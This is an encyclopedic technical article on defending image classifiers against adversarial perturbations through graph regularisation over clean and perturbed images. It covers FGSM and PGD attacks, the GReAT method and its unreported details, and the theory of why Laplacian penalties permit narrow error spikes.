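# Graph regularisation over clean and adversarially perturbed images as a defence for image classifiers

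## What problem is the graph meant to solve?

Graph regularisation over clean and perturbed images trains an image classifier, usually a neural network, to withstand small changes that an attacker makes to a picture to get a wrong label. The method uses a graph whose nodes are clean images, which come unmodified from the dataset, and perturbed copies, which an attack has altered slightly. Edges join images that should get the same label, and the training loss includes a penalty that grows when two linked images get different outputs. The method combines two older lines of research, on adversarial examples and on learning from graphs.

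### Adversarial examples and threat models

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the name "adversarial example" to an image altered almost invisibly to make a classifier mislabel it. They searched for the smallest change that would move a correctly classified image into a chosen wrong class, and found a very small one for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classifier still got about half the images right when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, while adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The weakness persists after a decade of work on it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of images that look identical to humans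 but still get different labels.

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker may do. A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could properly refute a claim of robustness. The permitted changes need a limit because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture could turn a cat into a dog, and the new label would then be correct. For images, the usual limit, written ε, applies to the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by at most 8 levels. The limit rests on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the clean image's label still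 holds for the perturbed copy.

The demanding tests are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel limit is a poor match for real attackers. They still favour keeping it, arguing that a network that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Researchers usually can't compute robust accuracy because there are too many perturbations to try, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

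### How an attack finds the perturbation

A network's loss, ℓ, is a number that measures how badly its output fits the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to move each one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

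x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y its label, θ the network's weights and x′ the perturbed copy. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative for each pixel value, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε.

A toy classifier takes four pixel values and computes one score, 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The clean image (0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4) is a cat and scores 0.2. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are (−, +, −, +), the opposite of the signs of the weights. Moving each pixel by ε = 0.05 in the direction of its gradient sign gives the perturbed copy (0.45, 0.65, 0.15, 0.45), which scores −0.2 and is classified as a dog. Each value changed by only 0.05, but all four changes lowered the score, by a total of 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4.

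Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this adding-up is the main cause of adversarial examples. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same size. Even an image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark, at 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, has 3,072 values. Deep networks are not linear, but they proved linear enough for the attack to work. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raised the error rate of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

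Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any pixel value more than ε from its clean value back to that limit. The number in a name like PGD-20 is the number of steps. In the toy example with α = 0.02, the score falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and then to −0.12. A third step would move every value 0.06 from its start, but the projection cuts this to 0.05, so PGD ends at the same image that FGSM reached in one step. The two agree because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and small steps that follow it can reach images that one long step misses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around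 each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

That conjecture offers little reassurance when the gradients themselves are uninformative. In gradient masking, a model's gradients mislead an attack although damaging perturbations still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. One cause is saturation, where the output probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computed loss and gradient are zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Training can also unintentionally produce gradients that point the wrong way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning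 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the other in part. A high score against PGD is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the standard test AutoAttack includes a black-box attack as well as white-box ones.

### Adversarial training and what it leaves out

The most direct defence is to train on perturbed copies and to regenerate them as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM copy equally. On MNIST this cut the error of one type of network on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form, as a min-max problem:

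min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against PGD. Athalye and colleagues tested this defence among their nine, found no sign of masked gradients and measured 47%, so its robustness was real but modest.

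The loss inside the square brackets compares the output for one perturbed image with a label. No term compares the outputs for two images, not even for a clean image and its perturbed copy. Images influence one another through the weights they share, but the objective contains no information about which images resemble each other. In *GReAT*, Bayram and Barner (2023) give this as their reason for adding a graph, writing that adversarial training "often overlooks the underlying data structure". Only experiments can show whether adding this information makes a network harder to fool.

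### The similarity graph and its penalty

A similarity graph records which data points are alike. In the standard construction, described in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), each data point is a node, and the edge between nodes i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ that is larger the more similar the two points are. A weight of zero means there is no edge. One common method links each point to its k nearest neighbours. Another links every pair with the weight exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which decreases with distance at a rate set by σ.

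Let g(xᵢ) be the vector that the network computes for image i. It may be the final output or an embedding, the vector of features from an earlier layer. The edge penalty is

R = Σ wᵢⱼ ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖²

with one term for each edge. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λR, where the coefficient λ sets how much the graph counts.

This sum has a compact matrix form. Let W be the table of weights and D the diagonal matrix whose entry dᵢ is the total weight of the edges at node i. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. If f lists one output number per node, then

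fᵀLf = Σᵢ dᵢfᵢ² − Σᵢ,ⱼ wᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ = ½ Σᵢ,ⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The second equality follows from expanding the square, since the weights at node i add up to dᵢ. The last sum runs over all ordered pairs, so it counts each edge twice. The ½ corrects for this, making fᵀLf exactly equal to the edge penalty. For vector outputs, the penalty is the sum of this expression over the coordinates. (Papers differ over the factor of ½, which λ can absorb.) For example, if three images form a chain with weights w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₃ = 0.5, and their outputs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the edge penalty is 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.19. The matrix form gives the same result, 1.79 − 1.60 = 0.19. The weaker edge contributes 0.18 of this because its outputs differ by 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the other edge, and the penalty squares these differences.

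No term can be negative, so the penalty is zero only when every pair of linked nodes has the same output. All nodes connected by a path of edges must then share a single output. A network that gives every image the same output meets this condition but is useless. In a classifier, the ordinary loss on the labels rules out that solution.

The penalty helps only if linked nodes share a label, because an edge between an image of a cat and an image of a dog would also pull the classifier's outputs for them together. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, explicitly assume that if two points are close in the intrinsic geometry of the data, their label probabilities are similar. "Intrinsic" means that distance is measured along the surface on which the data lie, rather than straight across the space of all possible images.

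### From label propagation to neural networks

Graph-based learning was first developed to deal with a shortage of labels, not to defend against attacks. In semi-supervised learning, a few examples have labels and many do not. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, represented both kinds as nodes of one weighted graph. Label propagation, which Zhu and Ghahramani published in 2002, fits the labelled nodes to their labels and uses the edge penalty to make neighbours agree, so labels spread along the edges. It makes predictions only for nodes already in the graph, not for images that arrive later. Belkin and colleagues removed this restriction by applying the penalty to a function of the input, which can also make predictions for new examples.

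Their functions were kernel methods, which have no stacked layers. In *Deep Learning via Semi-Supervised Embedding*, Weston, Ratle and Collobert (2008) applied the penalty to deep networks, at the output or any hidden layer, and added a term that pushes non-neighbouring points apart. With 50 labels on a set of 2,007 handwritten digits, a small network's error fell from 25.13% to 15.84%. They expected such gains only where points in the same cluster or on the same surface tend to share a label.

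Bui, Ravi and Ramavajjala (2017), in *Neural Graph Machines*, extended the scheme to several types of network and gave separate coefficients to edges between two labelled nodes, two unlabelled nodes, and one of each. They illustrate how the choice of labels matters with a strong edge between a picture of a cat and one of a dog. If the cat is labelled "animal", the edge correctly favours "animal" for the dog, but the same edge would do harm if the labels were "cat" and "dog". When every training image already has a label, only the edges between labelled nodes remain. The graph then has no missing labels to supply, and the penalty acts purely as a regulariser, a term that favours smoother functions. Szegedy and colleagues had found that deep networks lack the smoothness assumed by many kernel methods, in which tiny changes to an input leave the prediction unchanged.

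In every version of this defence, the nodes are images and the graph exists only during training. The finished classifier takes one image and returns one label, using the same amount of computation as a network trained without a graph. Defences for graph neural networks address a different problem, because those networks take graphs as input. *Graph Adversarial Training* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2019), for example, deals with data such as articles linked by citations. The prediction for one node in such a graph depends on its neighbours, so an attacker can make it wrong by perturbing them. This attack doesn't work on the image classifier, which uses no graph at test time.

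A graph of similar examples can easily include perturbed copies too. Neural Structured Learning, a Google software library that Juan and Ravi presented in *Introducing Neural Structured Learning in TensorFlow* (2019), accepts neighbours from an existing graph or from an attack that generates one for each example during training. Bayram and Barner use both kinds in the same training procedure.

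## How is the graph built and the classifier trained on it?

GReAT builds its graph before training the classifier. Bayram and Barner introduced the method in October 2023, using a small classifier with four convolutional layers. In May 2024 they revised the paper, keeping the same loss but adding a step-by-step algorithm and switching the main experiments to ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. They published the method in the journal IEEE Access that year.

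### From images to edges

GReAT compares images by their embeddings because two photographs of the same kind of flower can differ in nearly every pixel. DenseNet121, a 121-layer network pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, turns each clean image and each perturbed copy into an embedding, a vector of fixed length. Bayram and Barner chose this network because it is more complex than the classifier they train, and they expect complex networks to extract better features. Using a pretrained network also saves computation.

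The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) have a similarity of 0. It can be negative only if some features are negative, and Bayram and Barner treat 0 to 1 as the full range. The similarity of two linked images becomes the weight of their edge.

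A pair of images gets an edge only if its similarity reaches a preset threshold, and each node keeps at most its two most similar neighbours. An image with no neighbour above the threshold stays in the training set, but the edge penalty does not apply to it. Bayram and Barner do not report their threshold. The default for the graph-building function in TensorFlow's Neural Structured Learning library is 0.8, according to its documentation, *nsl.tools.build_graph*. That threshold would keep the 0.96 edge in the example above, but a threshold of 0.97 would remove it. A higher threshold excludes weaker resemblances but leaves more images without neighbours.

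A node can be clean or perturbed, and its two neighbours can be both clean, both perturbed or one of each, so there are six possible patterns. Bayram and Barner illustrate some of them with photographs of flowers. In one, both nearest neighbours of a clean image are perturbed, and in another, a perturbed image has one clean and one perturbed neighbour.

An own-copy link is an edge between a clean image and its own perturbed copy. The search as described does not guarantee one, because the copy must be among the image's two most similar nodes. Whether it is depends on how the perturbation affects the embedding from DenseNet121, which is not the network under attack. If the embedding changes only slightly, the image and its copy will probably be neighbours, but they will also share most of their other neighbours, so the copy adds few new connections to the graph.

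Perturbations made for one network often mislead others, though. If this perturbation misleads DenseNet121, the copy's embedding may land among images of another class, and the search will link the copy to them. Bayram and Barner do not report how often this happens. They show a two-dimensional plot in which perturbed flower images lie around clean ones, but readers can't tell from such a plot what share of the edges join images with different labels.

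### The loss and its four kinds of edge

TensorFlow's *The Neural Structured Learning Framework* describes a workflow in which the network receives each training image together with its neighbours and computes an embedding for each. GReAT also processes training images together with their neighbours. Each mini-batch contains training images, their neighbours in the graph and their perturbed copies. The classifier processes them all, and then one gradient step updates its weights.

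The loss therefore involves two sets of embeddings. Those from DenseNet121 determine which edges exist and how much each one weighs, and they stay fixed. The distances in the penalty are between embeddings from the final layer of the classifier, and they change as it trains. In compact form, Bayram and Barner minimise

L = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + ℓ(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ) ] + λ ( α₁₁P₁₁ + α₁₂P₁₂ + α₂₁P₂₁ + α₂₂P₂₂ )

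The first sum is the ordinary loss on each clean image xᵢ and its perturbed copy x′ᵢ, which share the label yᵢ. This part is adversarial training that weights clean and perturbed images equally. Each P is an edge penalty between an image and a set of neighbours. In the table, N(x) is the set of neighbours of x, g is the classifier's embedding and D is the distance between two embeddings.

| Penalty | Distance, before weighting | Effect |
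|---|---|---|
| P₁₁ | D(g(x), g(N(x))) | Draws a clean image towards its own neighbours |
| P₁₂ | D(g(x), g(N(x′))) | Draws a clean image towards the neighbours of its perturbed copy |
| P₂₁ | D(g(x′), g(N(x))) | Draws a perturbed copy towards the neighbours of the clean image |
| P₂₂ | D(g(x′), g(N(x′))) | Draws a perturbed copy towards its own neighbours |

GReAT adapts the loss of Bui and colleagues, who sorted edges by whether their two ends had labels. GReAT instead sorts them by whether the image is clean or perturbed and whose neighbours it is compared with. The loss has no separate term for the link between an image x and its perturbed copy x′. If x′ is among the neighbours of x, the distance between them counts in P₁₁, and if x is also among the neighbours of x′, it counts again in P₂₂.

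In their experiments, Bayram and Barner set all four α coefficients to 1, so every kind of edge contributes to the penalty. The penalty's overall strength then depends on λ, whose value they don't report. They name two distances for D, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute differences) and the L2 norm (the straight-line distance), but don't state which experiments used which.

Their paper also contains a second version of the loss, which differs from the first in more than notation:

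L = Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + α₁₁ Σᵢ ℓ_N(yᵢ, xᵢ, N(xᵢ)) + α₂₂ Σᵢ ℓ_N(yᵢ, x′ᵢ, N(x′ᵢ)) + α₃ Σᵢ ℓ(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ)

In the second version, a clean image and its perturbed copy are each compared only with their own neighbours, so P₁₂ and P₂₁ have no counterpart. The label loss on the perturbed copy gets an adjustable coefficient, α₃, and λ is dropped. The neighbour loss ℓ_N also takes the label yᵢ as an input, although an edge penalty does not need one. Bayram and Barner do not define ℓ_N further. It might measure distances between embeddings, or it might train the neighbours to produce yᵢ, which would be a much stronger requirement than agreement between neighbours. Their algorithm refers to this second version, but their remark about setting every α to 1 "to include all edges" follows the version with four kinds of edge.

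### A graph with four nodes

A small example shows what the penalty does to a perturbed copy. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the classifier outputs the probability of A. It gives 0.9 for a clean class A image a, 0.3 for its perturbed copy a′, 0.8 for another class A image b, and 0.1 for a class B image c. The attack has succeeded, since the classifier puts a′ in class B. The edges are a–a′ with weight 0.9, a–b with weight 0.8 and a′–c with weight 0.7. The a′–c edge wrongly connects images of different classes, because the perturbation has made a′ resemble c.

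With squared distances and each edge counted once, the penalty is

0.9 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.324 + 0.008 + 0.028 = 0.360

The own-copy link accounts for nine tenths of it. If the outputs for a, b and c stay fixed, the penalty is smallest when the output for a′ is the weighted average of its neighbours' outputs:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.55

This is just enough to put a′ back in class A, and it lowers the penalty to 0.26. If the own-copy link is missing, c is the only neighbour of a′, and the best value becomes 0.1, which favours the wrong class even more strongly than the attacked classifier did.

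The same edge also affects the clean image. With a′, b and c fixed, the penalty is smallest when the output for a falls from 0.9 to about 0.54, because the output for a′ is lower.

The label loss counteracts such mistakes, so the outcome depends on λ. For a′ the label loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of class A. If λ = 1, the best p for a′ is about 0.90 with or without the own-copy link, because the label loss outweighs the graph penalty. If λ = 10, the best p is about 0.60 with the link and 0.32 without it. The missing value of λ therefore matters, because the link decides the class of a′ only when the penalty is strong.

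GReAT's four-part penalty gives a different result from this simple one. If N(a) contains a′ and b, and N(a′) contains a and c, P₂₁ also compares a′ with b, although no edge joins them, and the link between a and its perturbed copy a′ counts twice. If the comparison between a′ and b has the same weight as the edge a–b, the best output for a′ rises from 0.55 to about 0.71. Without the link between a and a′, it is about 0.47, just on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The gain comes from comparing a′ with b, a neighbour of a. But P₁₂ likewise compares a with c, a neighbour of a′, so one wrong neighbour of the perturbed copy also affects the clean image's output.

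The compromise of 0.55 also depends on squaring the differences. With absolute differences, the simple penalty would be smallest at 0.9, because the heavier of the two edges at a′ would alone determine the minimum.

In a real network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so a change that brings a′ closer to a will also alter the outputs for thousands of other images. The example shows the direction in which the penalty pulls the outputs, but not the result of training.

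### The order of the steps

The algorithm in the 2024 revision by Bayram and Barner has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images with the ordinary loss.
2. Generate the perturbed copies.
3. Use label propagation on the graph to give labels to any unlabelled images.
4. Build the graph from the labelled, unlabelled and perturbed images.
5. Find the neighbours of every node.
6. Train the classifier with the GReAT loss.

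As printed, the algorithm generates the perturbed copies only once, in step 2, before it builds the graph. The copies are therefore attacks on the classifier from step 1. They may stop fooling the classifier during step 6, whereas ordinary adversarial training regenerates its copies as the classifier changes.

The paper's description may simplify what the code does. Regenerating the perturbed copies during training would be awkward for this graph, though, because each new copy would need a new DenseNet121 embedding and a new search for neighbours. Neural Structured Learning allows the clean part of the graph to stay fixed while a fresh copy is attached to each image during training, but the edges between perturbed copies and other images would then be out of date or missing. TensorFlow also provides a function that merges each labelled image with its neighbours and saves the result before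 training, so any perturbed copies included would stay the same throughout. Bayram and Barner do not say that they used either method.

The revision is also unclear about which attack produced the training copies. One passage describes making them with 10 steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, within a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Another says that FGSM was used for both training and testing to save time. That sentence also appears in Bayram and Barner's 2023 version, so it may be left over from the earlier experiments.

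The label propagation in step 3 needs a graph that does not exist until step 4. It might run on a preliminary graph of clean images, but the algorithm doesn't include one. For this step Bayram and Barner cite a paper on pseudo-labelling, a different technique in which a classifier's own most probable class becomes the label of an unlabelled image. They also write that "we use these node embeddings as input features to the neural network". Taken literally, this would put DenseNet121 in front of the classifier, and an attacker would have to attack both networks together. That reading fits poorly with the main experiments, where the classifier is more naturally understood as a ResNet-18 that receives images.

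Neither version of the paper points to released code that would answer these questions. The answers would affect what the results mean, because a classifier trained on fixed FGSM copies and one trained on fresh PGD copies have seen very different adversarial examples, whatever graph they use.

### What training costs

Bayram and Barner report that the computation in an epoch, one pass through the training data, is proportional to the number of edges. Bui and colleagues derived the same rule for their method by rewriting the loss as a sum over edges. If a labelled image has five edges, each edge is assigned a fifth of the image's label loss, so the image still counts once per epoch. Training can then draw mini-batches of edges instead of images. To reduce noise and speed up learning, Bui and colleagues drew edges from the same region of the graph so that some shared a node, and GReAT samples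 edges the same way.

Bayram and Barner train on 48,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images (80%). Adding one perturbed copy of each gives the graph 96,000 nodes, and two neighbours per node make at most 192,000 edges. For each training image, the classifier may have to process six images (the image, its copy and two neighbours of each), whereas adversarial training on clean and perturbed images needs two. The penalty can therefore triple the computation in a training step, though the increase is smaller if images in the same mini-batch share neighbours.

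PGD takes more computation than FGSM because it repeats the gradient computation at every step. Ten steps for each of 48,000 images require 480,000 gradient computations if the perturbed copies are made once, or 48 million if they are remade in each of 100 epochs. Bayram and Barner expect the extra computation to come from added edges, because in their account PGD gives each clean image a new perturbed neighbour at every step, while FGSM gives it only one. But standard PGD keeps only the last image, so it adds no more edges than FGSM.

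It also leaves out the search for neighbours. Comparing every pair among 96,000 nodes takes about 4.6 billion similarity calculations. The graph builder documented by TensorFlow has settings for locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors into groups and compares only vectors in the same group. If the copies never change, the search runs only once, at the start.

### Why the graph might help

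Bayram and Barner expect the graph to make the classifier's features more robust and improve its results on new images. Their explanation combines several mechanisms, each of which needs its own test.

One is that the penalty makes the outputs smoother around each image, so that a small perturbation changes them less. Own-copy links penalise this change directly. Adversarial training already asks for the same label on both images, but a classifier can satisfy it with a probability of 0.95 for the clean image and 0.55 for the copy. The penalty would shrink that gap. However, it acts only on the copies in the training set, and a new attack can search for a perturbation unlike any of them. A fair test would add only own-copy links to adversarial training, then run new attacks on the classifiers trained with and without them.

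Another proposed mechanism is that similar images share information. Bayram and Barner list better feature extraction through "neighboring information" among their contributions. This mechanism depends on cross-image links, which are edges between nodes that come from two different originals. If b is a typical cat and a an unusual one, linking them might teach the classifier features that hold for both and are harder to disturb. Comparing the full graph with one that has only own-copy links, which join an original to its own perturbed copy, would test this. Bayram and Barner train one version on clean images and their neighbours, and another on perturbed copies and their neighbours, but none with only own-copy links.

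Even if cross-image links helped, there could be more than one reason. The labels already group images by class, so linking random images of the same class might work just as well, which would make the similarity search unnecessary. The edges also include information from outside the training set, because DenseNet121 learned its features from ImageNet. Bayram and Barner attribute the benefit to the structure of the data, but it could also come from these ImageNet features, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't use. Building the graph from the classifier's own embeddings would distinguish between these two explanations.

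Unlabelled images may also make the classifier more robust. They can enter the graph as neighbours or receive labels through propagation, and Bayram and Barner cite earlier evidence that such images improve robustness. But adversarial training can use them without a graph, once another classifier has guessed their labels, so the graph would have to do better than that with the same images. In some experiments, Bayram and Barner cut the training set to 20% or 50% of the data to study the effect of having fewer labels. They do not state whether the other images stayed in the graph without labels or were removed. The experiments would test the use of unlabelled images only if those images stayed in the graph.

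## Is a graph of clean images enough?

A graph of clean images is simpler to build than GReAT's, because its nodes and edges don't depend on any attack. Bayram and Barner train such a version as a baseline. The edge penalty sums differences over many pairs of images, so it can be low even when a small perturbation of one image would be misclassified. An attacker needs only one such perturbation, so the graph may also need perturbed copies to protect the classifier.

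### Average and worst-case smoothness

With more and more images, and edges that become shorter as the images become denser, the edge penalty approaches an integral. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning*, use this limit to study what the penalty favours. Up to a constant, it is

J(f) = ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖² p(x)² dx

Here f is the output for one class, ∇f is its gradient with respect to the image, and p is the density of the data. The length of ∇f measures how steeply the output changes, so J is a weighted average of squared steepness. J can be small even if f is extremely steep somewhere, as long as the steep region is small or contains few images.

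Robust accuracy depends on the largest change in the output within the permitted perturbations of each image. In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, Jin and Rinard (2020) contrast resistance to perturbations, a local property that depends on the worst case, with smoothness over the data, a global property with average-case guarantees.

The density weighting creates another gap. J penalises steep changes less where data are rare, which is useful if the boundary between two classes runs through an empty region. But a perturbation can move an image off the surface on which natural images lie. Off that surface the density is zero, so steep changes add nothing to J.

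### The cost of a spike

A cone shows how little a narrow error costs. Suppose the output for the correct class is smooth except near a point x₀, where it drops by

max(0, 1 − ‖x − x₀‖ / r)

The drop is 1 at x₀ and shrinks to 0 at distance r. Inside this ball the gradient has length 1/r, so its square is 1/r². The volume of the ball in d dimensions is V r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With uniform density, the energy of the cone, meaning its contribution to J, is proportional to

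(1/r²) × V r^d = V r^(d−2)

A narrower cone of the same height is steeper, but in more than two dimensions its volume shrinks faster than its squared steepness grows. With d = 10 and r = 0.1, the cone is ten times as steep as one of radius 1 but adds only r^(d−2) = 10⁻⁸ times as much to the regularisation penalty. An attacker needs only one such cone within reach of a clean image, and once an attack is inside the cone, it can follow the gradient straight to the tip.

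This calculation assumes unlimited data, which is the best case for the graph. A real graph has finitely many nodes, and the penalty compares outputs only at those nodes, so a spike that contains no node adds nothing to the penalty.

The argument shows only that the penalty permits narrow spikes. Training might rarely produce them, because a network's architecture and training procedure favour some functions over others. But Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified point very close to every image they tried. The penalty would have to remove such points, and because it is an average, it does little to discourage them.

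### Unlimited unlabelled data does not help

Nadler and colleagues used the same cone to prove a theorem about learning from few labels. They fixed the number of labelled points, let the number of unlabelled points grow without limit, and asked which function fits the labels with the smallest edge penalty. In two or more dimensions, continuous functions can fit every label and make J arbitrarily small while approaching a constant everywhere except at the labelled points. The solution becomes almost flat, with a spike at each labelled point, so it gives almost no information about the unlabelled points. In two dimensions, the energy of a cone does not depend on its radius, so the proof uses a logarithmic spike instead.

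They demonstrated the effect with 3,000 points in a plane, from two overlapping clusters, one per class, with two labelled points in each. Almost every output was close to zero, and classifying points by the sign of the output gave an error of 45%. A better threshold separated the classes, but choosing one is hard without knowing the size of each class.

The output at a node depends on the probability that a random walk on the graph from that node reaches a positive label before a negative one. As the number of unlabelled nodes grows, the walk takes longer to reach any label, and its starting point has little effect on which label it reaches first. The probability is therefore nearly the same for every node.

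This failure depends on labels being rare. According to *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020), the share of labelled points must be well above h² to avoid it, where h is the distance over which the graph connects points, relative to the spatial extent of the whole dataset. Spikes form when the share is far below h². A training set in which every image has a label is safely above the threshold, so the theorem does not predict that a supervised classifier will become flat. However, a spike still adds little to the graph penalty, and it can just as easily lie between labelled images.

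### Penalising the steepest places

One remedy is to raise the differences to a higher power, so that large ones dominate the sum. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓₚ-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, studied the p-Laplacian penalty

Jₚ(f) = Σ wᵢⱼᵖ |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|ᵖ

where p is now an exponent rather than a density. With p = 2 this is the ordinary edge penalty, apart from the squared weights. In the limit of many points it approaches an integral of ‖∇f‖ᵖ, so the energy of the cone becomes proportional to r^(d−p). A narrow cone is expensive only if p is greater than d. The table gives the factor for r = 0.1.

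| Dimensions | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁰ |
| d = 2 | 1 | 10² | 10⁹ |
| d = 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 10⁸ |
| d = 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |

El Alaoui and colleagues found the same boundary in the learned functions. They predict that, with few labels and unlimited unlabelled data, the solution has spikes for p ≤ d and is smooth for p ≥ d + 1. A numerical example in *Analysis and algorithms for ℓₚ-based semi-supervised learning on graphs* (2019) uses two labelled and 100,000 unlabelled points on a square. With p = 2, the learned surface is nearly constant except for spikes at the labelled points, and it becomes smoother as p grows.

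The condition p > d is necessary but not sufficient to prevent spikes. *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017) proves that spikes still form if the connection distance shrinks too slowly as points are added. Within that distance, a spike in the graph is indistinguishable from a single unusual node.

As p goes to infinity, the penalty depends only on the largest weighted difference across any edge. This is Lipschitz learning, named after the Lipschitz constant, the maximum steepness of a function. It removes spikes, but El Alaoui and colleagues showed that the influence of the data density fades as p increases and disappears at infinity. In one dimension, Lipschitz learning draws a straight line between two labelled points wherever the unlabelled points lie, while p = 2 concentrates the change in the gap between clusters, where a class boundary usually belongs.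 They recommend p = d + 1, which gives a smooth function while keeping as much sensitivity to the density as possible.

Whether Lipschitz learning loses sensitivity to the data density depends on how the edges are weighted. Calder (2017), in *Consistency of Lipschitz learning with infinite unlabeled data and finite labeled data*, proved that the method has a sensible limit and is insensitive to the density when weights depend only on distance. With self-tuning weights, which adjust to the data, it becomes highly sensitive to the density, and the choice of weights controls the degree of sensitivity.

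These remedies are hard to transfer to image classifiers. Here d is the dimension of the surface on which the images lie, which nobody knows exactly and which may be large. If p had to be 50, doubling a difference would multiply its contribution by about 10¹⁵, and a few edges would determine the penalty. More importantly, a higher power corrects the averaging but adds no nodes, and even a strict limit on every edge constrains the network's outputs only at the nodes. The network can give two clean images similar outputs and still misclassify a point between them or just beside one.

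### Two defences built from clean images

*Laplacian Networks* (Rosar Kos Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) also tests clean-image graphs directly. Its method limits how abruptly the network separates the classes from one layer to the next, rather than pulling linked outputs together. The reasoning is that a network that gives different labels to two very close images must stretch the small distance between them into a large one, and spreading this stretching over many layers should avoid sharp transitions.

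For each mini-batch of 100 images, the method builds a similarity graph before and after each layer, using that layer's features. Let s_c be a list with a 1 for every image of class c and a 0 for every other image. If L is the graph Laplacian, then

q(c) = s_cᵀ L s_c

is the total weight of the edges that join class c to other classes. The penalty for one layer is the absolute value of the change in this quantity, summed over the classes:

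δ = | Σ_c [ q_after(c) − q_before(c) ] |

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus γ times the average δ over the layers. Suppose a batch has two cats and a dog. The dog's similarities to the cats are 0.6 and 0.5 before a layer, and 0.4 and 0.1 after it. For each class, q falls by 0.6, from 1.1 to 0.5, so δ is 1.2. The similarity between the two cats does not affect δ. The best setting that Rosar Kos Lassance and colleagues found uses L² instead of L.

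They note that their criterion averages over all distances and does not limit each pair separately. It therefore has the weakness that the cone illustrates, and the experiments are consistent with this. *Representing Deep Neural Networks Latent Space Geometries with Graphs* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2020) reports that on CIFAR-10 the penalty reduced the error under attack from 66.3% to 49.5%, while the error on clean images rose from 11.1% to 13.2%. The attack was one-step FGSM at a signal-to-noise ratio of 33, and *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues, 2021) describes the attacks in these experiments as weak.

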